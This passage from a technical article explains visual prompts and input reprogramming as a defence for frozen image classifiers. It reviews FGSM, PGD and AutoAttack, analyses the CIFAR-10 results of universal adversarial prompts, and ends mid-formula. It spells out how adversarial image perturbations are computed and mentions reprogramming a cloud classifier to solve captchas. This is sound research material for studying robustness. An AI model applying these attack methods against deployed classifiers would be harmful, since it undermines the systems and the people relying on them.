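# Adversarially Trained Visual Prompts and Input Reprogramming for Frozen Image Classifiers

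## What are visual prompts and input reprogramming?

A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixel values that a user adds to every image, or places around it, before the image enters an image classifier. Training adjusts only the pattern and leaves the classifier's weights frozen. Input reprogramming uses such a pattern to give a frozen classifier a new task. It also needs a label mapping, which assigns the classifier's original output classes to the new task's classes. Researchers first built these patterns in 2018 as a form of attack. By 2022 others were using them to adapt large models by training few parameters, and that year one group tried them as a defence.

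A classifier may work well on ordinary photographs but fail on ones that an attacker has altered slightly. Retraining would help, but it takes a great deal of computation, and the owner may have bought the model or have other reasons not to change it. Computing a fixed pattern once and adding it to every input would take far less computation and leave the model unchanged. *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) studies this defence on ResNet18, an 18-layer network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without the defence, the network classified 94.92% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 0% after a standard ten-step attack.

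### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1. A common rule, the ℓ∞ limit, caps the change to any single value at ε. With ε = 8/255, the setting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker may move each colour value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker has 3,072 small moves to make, all at once. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Take an image $x$ with $d$ colour values that a classifier $f$ correctly puts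 in class $y$. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can fool neural networks because the networks are nearly linear. Suppose a unit multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The size of $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the size of the image, but the change in the total grows with $n$, and a 224 × 224 color image has about 150,000 values. In their demonstration, a change the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit encoding switched the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave to a photograph.

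From the same argument they derived the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ (a measure of its error) with respect to the pixels, and takes one step of full size in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

FGSM is cheap but crude. As Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its purpose was speed and not the best possible attack, and many smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes those smaller steps, each of size α:

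$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y))\big).$$

Here Π moves any value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. The attack often starts from a random point inside the limit, and "PGD-10" means PGD with ten steps.

Whether a defence looks effective can depend on the strength of the attack used to test it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested one hardened CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The network's robust accuracy, the share of all test images it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

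Even PGD can make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein show that when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the classifier's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any decisions, and the attack starts to work. To test defences more reliably, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one of them with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the classifier. They ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 of the models. They recommended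 it as a minimal test for any new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), scores its entries with AutoAttack.

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step the trainer attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum,

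$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a standard accuracy (the share of unattacked test images classified correctly) of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so the 45.8% robust accuracy had a price. It was also slow to obtain. They used seven PGD steps per batch, each with its own pass forward and back through the network, so one update of the weights costs roughly eight times what it would in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues give this expense, and the difficulty of applying such training to a model that is already fixed, as their reason for looking at prompts.

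### Where the prompt goes, and when

The defence depends on the order of events. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the attacker first changes the image $x$ into $x'$, then the defender adds the prompt δ, and the frozen classifier outputs a class for $x' + \delta$. The attacker has to stay within ε of the original image, while the prompt has no such limit and may be plainly visible. However, the attacker can tailor the change to each image, whereas a universal prompt has to work for every image. An attack is prompt-unaware if it is computed on the frozen classifier alone and prompt-aware if it is computed through the prompt, and a defence can appear much stronger against one than the other.

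The simplest prompt is as large as the image and covers all of it:

$$\tilde{x} = x' + \delta .$$

An attacked image is the original plus the attacker's change, $x' = x + \eta$. Adding the prompt $\delta$ gives $x + \delta + \eta$, which still contains all of $\eta$. Any protection from the prompt must therefore come from moving the image to a region where the classifier reacts less to $\eta$.

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, preferred a prompt that occupies only a border inside the image. With a mask $M$ that is 1 in a band along the edges and 0 in the middle, the formula is

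$$\tilde{x} = x' + M \odot \delta ,$$

where ⊙ means multiplication value by value. They resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels and used a band 30 pixels wide. This gives 69,840 trainable values, and the band covers about 46% of the picture. Chen and colleagues set the width of their prompt to 8. On a 32 × 32 image a band of that width along all four sides takes up three quarters of the area.

Does the attack survive under the border? With plain addition it does, as before. It does not survive if the defender pastes the border over the picture:

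$$\tilde{x} = (1 - M) \odot x' + M \odot \delta .$$

The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula of this masked kind for prompts that a small network generates for each image. Pasting erases both the attacker's changes and the photograph in the band, but the middle remains open to attack. Addition can also erase the attacker's changes accidentally, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If the prompt adds 0.9 to a value of 0.4 and the software clips the result to 1, a change of 0.03 by the attacker makes no difference. Chen and colleagues require $x + \delta$ to stay in range for any $x$. Taken literally, this leaves the prompt almost no room, since a pixel that is black in one photograph may be white in another, so an implementation presumably has to clip or overwrite.

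A frame avoids the overlap. The image sits, at reduced size if necessary, in the centre of a larger canvas, and the prompt fills the rest. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, wrote it as

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{pad}(x') + \tanh(W \odot M),$$

where pad places the small image on the empty canvas, $W$ holds the values to learn, $M$ is 0 in the centre and 1 in the frame, and tanh keeps the result within the range of valid pixels. No part of the picture lies under the frame, so the frame overwrites none of the attacker's changes. If the defender first has to shrink the picture, the shrinking blends neighbouring pixels and will blunt some attacks, though an attacker who knows about it can allow for it.

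All of these prompts consist of pixels. Xiao and colleagues explain that the similarly named "visual prompt tuning" instead inserts learned vectors (tokens) among the internal features of a network, typically a transformer.

### From attack to tool to defence

Elsayed and colleagues were studying attacks, not defences. They wanted to show that an attacker could make someone else's classifier perform a task of the attacker's choosing, whereas earlier attacks had made classifiers give wrong answers. In one of their examples, an attacker uses a cloud photo service's classifier to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that keep automated accounts out.

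They took six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and adapted each to three unrelated tasks by training a separate frame for each network and task. The easiest task was counting the white squares, between one and ten, in a 36 × 36 pixel picture placed at the center of a 299 × 299 canvas. The first ten ImageNet classes were arbitrarily assigned to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. On 100,000 new pictures, the six networks' accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99%. Test accuracy was 95.0% to 97.5% on handwritten digits from MNIST and 58.6% to 69.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs, which were harder.

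To test whether the frames relied on a likeness between digits and photographs, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits so that they no longer resembled images. Accuracy was still about 97%. The trained weights did matter. With random weights, five of the six networks stayed below 46% on ordinary MNIST, though the sixth reached 93%, and the researchers acknowledge that the failures may have a simple cause such as badly scaled weights. They also reprogrammed an adversarially trained ImageNet network. It reached 97.52% on MNIST, against 97.53% for the ordinary version, so training the network to resist small perturbations did almost nothing to prevent its reuse.

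Their paper contains a short argument about what a prompt can do in principle. A prompt is a constant, and adding a constant to the input has the same effect as changing the bias terms (fixed offsets) in the network's first layer. Now suppose the whole model were linear, with weights $v_x$ on the image and $v_\delta$ on the prompt. Its output would be

$$v_x^\top x + v_\delta^\top \delta .$$

The second term is the same for every image, so it can bias the model towards some classes but cannot change how the model processes the image. Reprogramming therefore works only because later layers are nonlinear, which lets the constant term interact with the image. This applies to prompts for any purpose, including protection.

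Two years later, in *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) reversed the attacker's method by searching for the change that minimises the loss rather than the one that maximises it. They considered cases where people can alter the physical objects to be recognised, such as a drone operator who can paint the landing pad or the owner of a factory robot who can put stickers on the parts. They learned one patch for each class by placing it on training images of that class at random positions and angles and adjusting its pixels to lower the loss. A patch covering 5% of the image raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by 26.3%. On photographs with simulated damage, such as noise or bad weather, the average gain over 15 kinds of damage was 31.7 points.

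These figures do not carry over to a defender who receives unknown images. Whoever attaches the patch already knows what the object is and can design the patch to indicate its class. Salman and colleagues note that someone who controlled every pixel could write the correct label into the image. Their tests also corrupted the image after the patch was added, as when fog obscures a sticker, whereas a defender adds the prompt to an image that is already corrupted. Corruptions like fog, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not optimized to raise the classifier's loss.

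Bahng and colleagues popularized the idea and gave it its present name, by analogy with text prompts for language models. They overlooked the work on adversarial reprogramming in the first version of their paper. After readers pointed out the connection, they withdrew their claim that the method was new and wrote in the change log that, for pure vision models, visual prompting and adversarial reprogramming are "essentially the same". Their contribution was to test the method at scale, on 12 datasets and four large models. One was CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions and can therefore take class names as text. A single border prompt raised CLIP's average accuracy from 54.2% to 78.2%. A linear probe, which trains one new output layer on the frozen network's features, reached 83.1%, and retraining all the weights reached 86.9%.

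The other three models were ordinary classifiers, on which prompting averaged between 25.7% and 32.6%, against roughly 72% for linear probes. The arbitrary label mapping seems to be part of the reason. In a small test with cats and dogs, a ResNet-50 reached 100% when "dog" was mapped to an ImageNet dog class and 62.5% when the two were swapped. Bahng and colleagues also found that one prompt helps more on datasets whose images look alike, which fits their suspicion that a single pattern cannot cover a varied set. They call their prompts robust to describe how they handle a change of surroundings, such as tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, and their tests did not involve an attacker.

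*Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level* (2022) also borrowed two techniques from work on adversarial examples that transfer between models: varying the inputs and normalising the gradients. It reported an average accuracy of 82.5% with CLIP on 12 datasets, 5.2 points above the previous best prompting method.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether a prompt could protect a classifier as well as adapt it. They kept the min-max objective of adversarial training but minimized over the prompt instead of the network's weights, and they tried both a universal prompt and class-wise prompts, one for each class. Their classifier kept its original task. The same question came up later for classifiers reused on a new task, and *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* describes the many earlier reprogramming methods as not considering adversarial robustness.

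## How is one prompt for all images trained against attacks, and what does it gain?

An ordinary visual prompt has one purpose, which is to make a frozen classifier's average loss on unattacked images as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big].$$

The weights θ appear in the formula but stay fixed, and only the prompt δ changes. To turn this into a defence, Chen and colleagues added a second term, the loss on the worst image that an attacker could make from each training image:

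$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

They call this universal adversarial visual prompting, or U-AVP. As before, the prompt has to stay within a range of allowed values.

The second term is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training loss with the prompt inserted. Adversarial training minimizes the loss over θ, so every layer of the network can change in response to the attacks, whereas here the minimization is over only δ, a constant added to the input. For classifiers reused on a new task, *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* uses the same kind of loss to train the input change together with the label mapping, which is applied after the frozen network.

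The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is very large, the attacks hardly count and U-AVP is close to ordinary prompting. If λ is 0, only the attacked images count. Chen and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout, which gives the two terms equal weight. The worst-case loss is still at least as large as the clean loss for every image, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. On a classifier with no robustness it is far larger, and it dominates the sum at the start of training.

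### One training step

Training alternates between the attacker's problem and the defender's. For a batch of $B$ photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, one step goes as follows.

1. The trainer attacks each photograph with ten steps of PGD, adding the current prompt to the image before each pass through the classifier. The prompt does not change during the attack. The result, $x'_i$, is an image tailored to defeat the classifier with this particular prompt in place.
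2. The trainer adds the prompt to the attacked image and to the unattacked original, and computes how each of the two losses would respond to a small change in δ.
3. The trainer averages these gradients over the batch and moves δ a short way in the direction that lowers the average loss.
4. If the new δ lies outside the allowed range, the trainer projects it back to the nearest allowed value.

In its simplest form, the update in the last three steps is

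$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{C}\Big(\delta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[\lambda\,\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i) + \nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x'_i+\delta), y_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $\Pi_C$ is the projection and η is the learning rate, which Chen and colleagues started at 0.1 and lowered along a cosine curve. The next batch meets the new prompt, and the trainer has to compute its attacks afresh, since images that defeated the old prompt may not defeat the new one.

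The update treats $x'_i$ as fixed, although a different prompt would have led to a different attack. Adversarial training of the weights does the same. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut, under some smoothness conditions, when the attack has found the true maximum, but ten steps of PGD only come close to that maximum.

The classifier receives only the sum $x' + \delta$. Where the prompt covers the image, a small change to a colour value therefore has the same effect on the loss whether the attacker or the defender makes it, so both use the same gradient. The attacker uses it to increase the loss on each image separately, while the defender averages it over the batch to reduce the loss with a single prompt. If making a border pixel lighter would reduce the loss on one photograph but increase it equally on another, the two gradients cancel and the pixel stays as it is.

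Training a prompt saves less computation per step than one might expect compared with retraining the classifier. The ten attack steps take as much computation as they would in adversarial training, and the update adds passes for the attacked and the clean images, for a total of about twelve forward and backward passes. The trainer does avoid computing gradients for the weights in the update, and has far fewer numbers to store and adjust. The saving is clearer after training, when the prompt requires one addition per image.

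### The result on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested U-AVP on the ResNet18 with ordinary training, using ε = 8/255 for both training and testing. They give the prompt's width as 8 and follow Bahng and colleagues' formulation of prompting, so the prompt is most likely an eight-pixel-wide border inside the 32 × 32 image.

The table gives their results in per cent, with PGD attacks of 10 to 100 steps. The last column shows calculated values for a classifier that gives every image the same answer.

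| | No prompt | Ordinary prompt | U-AVP | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 94.92 | 94.48 | 27.75 | 10 |
| PGD-10 | 0 | 0 | 16.9 | 10 |
| PGD-20 | 0 | 0 | 16.81 | 10 |
| PGD-50 | 0 | 0 | 16.81 | 10 |
| PGD-100 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 10 |

The ordinary prompt serves as a control because it is the same size but was trained without the worst-case term in the objective. It lowered standard accuracy by less than half a point and gave no robustness, so a learned pattern does not disrupt the attack just by being present. Both the 16.9% robust accuracy and the loss of about 67 points in standard accuracy must therefore come from the worst-case term.

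Chen and colleagues put the gain at "around 18%" in their text, slightly above the figure in their table. Increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images, so PGD was evidently close to its limit after ten steps. A better attack may still exist. Chen and colleagues also say only that the test attacks were made "against the victim model", so it is unclear whether they were computed with the prompt in place.

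### Compared with a constant answer

A robust accuracy of 16.9% is higher than 0%, but a classifier can reach 10% without recognising anything. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its ten classes, so a classifier that always answered "frog" would be right on 10% of them. Its answer would not depend on the image, so no attack could change it, and its accuracy would be 10% both with and without attacks.

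U-AVP gains 6.9 points of robust accuracy and 17.75 points of standard accuracy over this baseline. With 10,000 test images, a 6.9-point gap is much too large to be due to the choice of test images, so the prompted classifier does retain some information about attacked images, though not much. For comparison, a classifier that labeled every cat and ship correctly under any attack, and called everything else a ship, would have a robust accuracy of 20%.

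Keeping a high share of correct answers under attack is weak evidence of robustness when standard accuracy is as low as U-AVP's. U-AVP keeps 61% of its correct answers (16.9 out of 27.75), a higher share than many properly hardened networks keep, but the constant classifier keeps 100%.

There is also reason to expect training to push the prompt towards making the classifier give a constant answer. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A classifier that always gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image, attacked or not. With λ = 1, its clean and attacked losses add up to 4.6. The unprompted ResNet18 has a small clean loss, but an attack that lowers the probability of the correct class to one in a million adds 13.8. A prompt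 that drowned out the photograph and left the classifier undecided would therefore greatly reduce the loss that U-AVP minimises, compared with no prompt. We can't tell from accuracy figures whether the learned prompt works partly in this way. We would need to know how often the classifier gives each answer, and Chen and colleagues plot those counts for their class-wise prompts instead.

Suppose a share $q$ of incoming images are attacked and all mistakes are equally bad. Without a prompt, the classifier gets $94.92(1-q)$ per cent of images right, since it fails on all attacked images. With U-AVP, it gets $27.75(1-q) + 16.9q$ per cent right. The prompt therefore improves overall accuracy only when $q$ is above about 0.80, and with that many attacks it would probably be better to turn the classifier off.

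Retraining the weights gains much more robustness than U-AVP does for the standard accuracy it loses. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had a standard accuracy of 84.22% and a robust accuracy of 44.94% under AutoAttack, against 94.83% and 0% for the undefended network. By the same calculation, retraining improves overall accuracy once more than about 19% of images are attacked. If anything, the comparison favours U-AVP, which was tested only against PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Even so, adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. The retrained network scored below 3% against C&W and DDN, which search for the smallest overall change that causes an error instead of capping the change to each colour value.

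Chen and colleagues report U-AVP's results for only one value of λ, and other values would presumably give a different balance of standard and robust accuracy. A larger λ would move the prompt back towards the ordinary one, which has 94.48% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A value in between might offer a more usable compromise, but U-AVP's robust accuracy is only 16.9% even after it gives up most of the standard accuracy, so there is not much to trade.

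### How much the prompt can adjust

Bahng and colleagues give a formula for the number of trainable values in a border of width $p$ inside an image with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$. For Chen and colleagues' prompt it gives

$$2Cp(H+W-2p) = 2 \times 3 \times 8 \times (32+32-16) = 2{,}304 .$$

A ResNet18 has roughly 11 million weights, nearly 5,000 times the number of values in the prompt. If the prompt instead covered the whole image, it would have 3,072 values, and the ResNet18 would still have roughly 3,600 times as many weights.

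The small number of values in U-AVP's prompt does not fully explain its result, because even small prompts can affect ordinary accuracy. Bahng and colleagues found that changing a single pixel raised CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, by 3%. Accuracy improved with larger prompts up to about 70,000 values, then began to fall.

They also used a border prompt to make an ImageNet ResNet-50 classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with an arbitrary label mapping. The network had never been trained on CIFAR-10, but it classified 54.5% of the photographs correctly, almost twice U-AVP's standard accuracy. Their border had 69,840 values, about 30 times as many as Chen and colleagues', and did not have to withstand attacks. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that requiring robustness is a large part of U-AVP's difficulty. Chen and colleagues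 attribute the difficulty to the limited learning capacity of a prompt that is the same for every image, so they went on to train a separate prompt for each class.

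## Why does a fixed change to the input struggle against attacks made for each image?

Chen and colleagues do not test their explanation that a universal prompt has too little capacity. Capacity here means the range of classifiers that a defender can obtain from one frozen classifier by changing the prompt. If that range is narrow, it may not include a robust classifier, however well the defender trains the prompt.

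*Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of this argument for reprogramming. In its method, a small network takes each image and generates a mask that strengthens or weakens a shared pattern at each pixel. A defender can use these masks to get any classifier that the shared pattern alone can give, so the best loss with the masks is at least as low. The proof covers ordinary loss, but the same reasoning would apply to the loss under attack.

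"At least as low" does not specify the size of the improvement. On 11 datasets, the masks raised a reprogrammed ResNet-18's average accuracy without attacks from 46.85% to 52.53%. When Cai and colleagues dropped the shared pattern and let the small network generate the whole change, the average fell to 42.59%, so varying the change by image is evidently not enough by itself. They also found that training a shared pattern raised the loss on some training images while lowering the average loss.

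### Moving the images

Write $g$ for the classifier with the prompt in place. Then

$$g(x) = f(x+\delta), \qquad \nabla g(x) = \nabla f(x+\delta).$$

The second equation is the chain rule, but it has a consequence that Chen and colleagues do not state. The prompted classifier has the same gradient at a photograph $x$ as the frozen classifier has at $x+\delta$, the photograph plus the prompt. Similarly, adding the prompt turns every image within ε of $x$ into a point within ε of $x+\delta$. The prompt shifts the input but cannot change the function the frozen classifier computes. Ignoring clipping, the prompted classifier therefore withstands all attacks within ε of $x$ exactly when the frozen classifier already gives the right class everywhere within ε of $x+\delta$.

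PGD found a misclassified input within ε of every test image that the unprompted ResNet18 had classified correctly. A useful prompt therefore has to shift images to regions where the classifier is correct and stays correct under any perturbation within ε. But the prompt adds the same change to every image, so it can't alter the differences between images. Adversarially training the classifier can instead move the boundaries between classes.

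A border that the defender pastes over the picture is an exception, since the gradient in the band is then zero.

### Shifting the biases

The same limit shows up inside the network. If the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds biases $b$, then

$$W(x+\delta) + b = Wx + (b + W\delta).$$

Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that adding a prompt is equivalent to changing the biases. The attacker's change η still adds $W\eta$ to the first layer's sums, whatever the prompt is.

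A prompt also limits the defender's choice of biases. If the first layer has $k$ units and the image has $d$ values, the possible shifts $W\delta$ span at most $d$ dimensions, so the defender cannot set every unit's shift independently when $k$ is larger than $d$. The version of ResNet18 that researchers usually run on CIFAR-10 has 65,536 first-layer outputs (64 filters at each of 32 × 32 positions), while the image has 3,072 values.

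An eight-pixel border is even more limited. The first-layer filters in that version cover 3 × 3 pixels, so at 196 of the 1,024 positions, all in the centre of the picture, they do not overlap the border, and the first layer responds to the attack exactly as it would without a prompt. The border can affect those parts of the image only in later layers, which combine information from wider areas.

### A linear example

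An invented example shows what shifting a bias achieves when there are no later layers. A classifier multiplies each of 100 pixels by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and a bias, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Half the photographs are cats, which all score +0.2, and half are dogs, which all score −0.2, so standard accuracy is 100%.

With ε = 8/255, an attacker who moves every pixel in the harmful direction changes the score by

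$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 100 \times 0.1 \approx 0.31 .$$

That is enough to make the classifier label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, so robust accuracy is 0%. If the defender's prompt adds 0.015 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.015 from each pixel with a negative weight, every score rises by 0.15.

| | Cat's score | Dog's score |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt, no attack | +0.20 | −0.20 |
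| No prompt, attack | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Prompt, no attack | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Prompt, attack | +0.04 | +0.26 |

The cats are now safe, but the dogs are more exposed than before. Robust accuracy has risen from 0% to 50%, which a classifier that always answered "cat" would also reach. (The prompted classifier does at least keep its standard accuracy of 100%.)

No other prompt does better. Protecting the cats requires an offset above +0.11 and protecting the dogs requires one below −0.11, so no offset protects both. The two classes' scores are 0.4 apart, but protecting both would require a gap of more than 0.63, twice the distance that the attacker can move a score. An offset can't widen the gap because it shifts both classes' scores by the same amount.

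Adversarial training of the prompt would not reach even the 50%. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an offset of 0.15 raises the average loss under attack from 0.752 to 0.754, because it increases the loss on dogs slightly more than it reduces the loss on cats. It also raises the clean loss. Training would therefore end with an offset of zero and a robust accuracy of zero.

Retraining the weights could solve the problem completely. Suppose the classes differ in only ten pixels, all with weight +0.1. These pixels are 0.7 in cat photographs and 0.3 in dog photographs, while all other pixels are 0.5 in every photograph. The other 90 weights don't help distinguish cats from dogs, but they account for 0.28 of the attacker's 0.31 reach. Setting them to zero and adjusting the bias leaves the scores at +0.2 and −0.2 and cuts the attacker's reach to 0.03, which is too small to change the classification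 of any photograph.

Trained networks with nonlinear units can behave in much the same way. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. They assume two classes of reasonable size and training images that are nearly orthogonal and not too numerous. If training runs long enough with very small steps and fits all the images, a single small vector $z$ can flip the network's answer on every training image when it is subtracted from images in the positive class and added to images in the negative class. In their experiments, the same kind of perturbation changed nearly all the predicted labels in datasets much larger than the theorem allows.

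Using $z$ as a prompt would therefore severely hurt accuracy on one class, and using $-z$ would do the same to the other. The attacker in this theorem only needs to choose the sign according to the image's class, as in the example of the cats and dogs. A universal prompt has the same sign for every image, so in these cases it is at a disadvantage even against an attacker with only two perturbations to choose from.

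### Switching off sensitive units

A prompt can block attacks through a ReLU unit by lowering the unit's sum so far that no attack within ε can bring it back above zero. The unit then outputs zero for every such attack.

A small change to the cat and dog classifier shows this. The 90 uninformative pixels now feed into a ReLU unit, whose sum is 0.3 for every unattacked photograph. The final score subtracts 0.3 to compensate, so the scores are still +0.2 and −0.2. The attacker can lower or raise the unit's sum by 0.28, which keeps it above zero, so the full attack still moves the score by 0.31 and robust accuracy is still 0%.

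Now the defender uses a prompt that does two things:

- It changes each of the 90 pixels by about 0.067 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the unit's sum from 0.3 to −0.3. An attack can raise it to −0.02 at most, so the unit stays off.
- It raises the ten informative pixels by 0.3 each, which gives back the 0.3 that the final score has lost.

The scores are again +0.2 and −0.2, but the attacker can now move them by only 0.03. Robust accuracy is 100%, standard accuracy is still 100%, and the defender has not changed any weights. All the unattacked pixels also stay between 0 and 1.

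The example is easier to defend than a real network. The unit carries no information about cats or dogs, its sum is the same for every photograph, and the prompt can adjust the two groups of pixels separately. In a real network, the sum varies from image to image, so a shift that switches the unit off for most images may leave it on for others. The prompt also shifts the many other units that receive input from the same pixels.

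The bigger difficulty is that the sensitive units may be the ones the classifier needs. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) cites earlier work that attributes much of the vulnerability to attack to useful features of the training data that generalise well. A prompt that switches off the units responding to those features would protect the classifier but also make it worse at its task. That would fit U-AVP's large loss of standard accuracy, though Chen and colleagues do not report which units their prompt affects.

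Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, fix all the weights of a one-layer ReLU network at random and train only its biases. They prove that if the network is wide enough, then with high probability some choice of biases brings it as close as desired to any given continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. The proof relies on a huge random network containing a smaller one that nearly computes the desired function, with the biases switching off all the other units. A robust classifier's scores can be such a function, so the fact that a prompt only shifts biases does not prove that it must fail.

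The difficulty is that these networks are much wider than their inputs. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, a network with 32,000 units took images of 784 pixels and, with only its biases trained, nearly matched a fully trained network on most of seven image tasks. A prompt on the same images would have only 784 values with which to set 32,000 biases, so it could produce very few of the possible combinations. The proof uses far wider networks, and Williams and colleagues treat it as showing that suitable biases exist, not as a guide to the size required.

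### The attacker moves second

The defender fixes the prompt δ before any attack. An attacker who knows δ then chooses a change η for each image. If the defender could instead choose the prompt after seeing η, setting δ = −η would restore the original image exactly.

The value of moving later can be written as a chain of inequalities, which holds for any classifier. Write $L$ for the loss on $x+\eta+\delta$, with η inside the attacker's limit:

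$$\min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\eta} L\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\max_{\eta} L\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\eta}\min_{\delta} L\Big].$$

The left-hand value is for the universal prompt, which the defender chooses once for all images. In the middle, the defender can choose a new prompt for each image, but must do so before the attack. On the right, the defender chooses after seeing the attack. The middle and right-hand values are idealised because they are calculated with a defender who can use the correct label, which no real defender has. Real defences that compute a change for each incoming image fall short of these values, and an attacker may be able to anticipate the computation.

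However, moving first cannot fully explain the problem. In adversarial training, the defender also fixes the weights before the attacker chooses, yet Mądry and colleagues' network still classified 45.8% of test images correctly under attack. The difference between the two defences is how much the defender can set in advance.

If every unit in the first layer has its own bias, the best retrained network must be at least as robust as the best prompted one, because retraining can change those biases to reproduce the prompt's effect. This does not strictly follow for a convolutional network like ResNet18, which uses one bias per filter at all positions. A prompt can shift the same filter's output by different amounts in different parts of the image, and retraining the shared biases does not directly reproduce that.

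### Do the images need the same change?

To go from the linear example to a real network, we need to measure how far the changes that would help different images agree. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) study this for ordinary reprogramming in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, using a linear approximation of the loss. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on image $i$ with respect to its pixels, and $\bar g$ is the average of these gradients over $n$ images, then adding a prompt $\delta$ changes the average loss by about $\delta^\top \bar g$. When each value of the prompt may lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is −1 where the average gradient is positive and +1 where it is negative. This lowers the average loss by about $\|\bar g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $\bar g$.

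Zheng and colleagues measure how far the gradients of different images cancel with an alignment score,

$$r = \frac{\|\bar g\|_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|_1},$$

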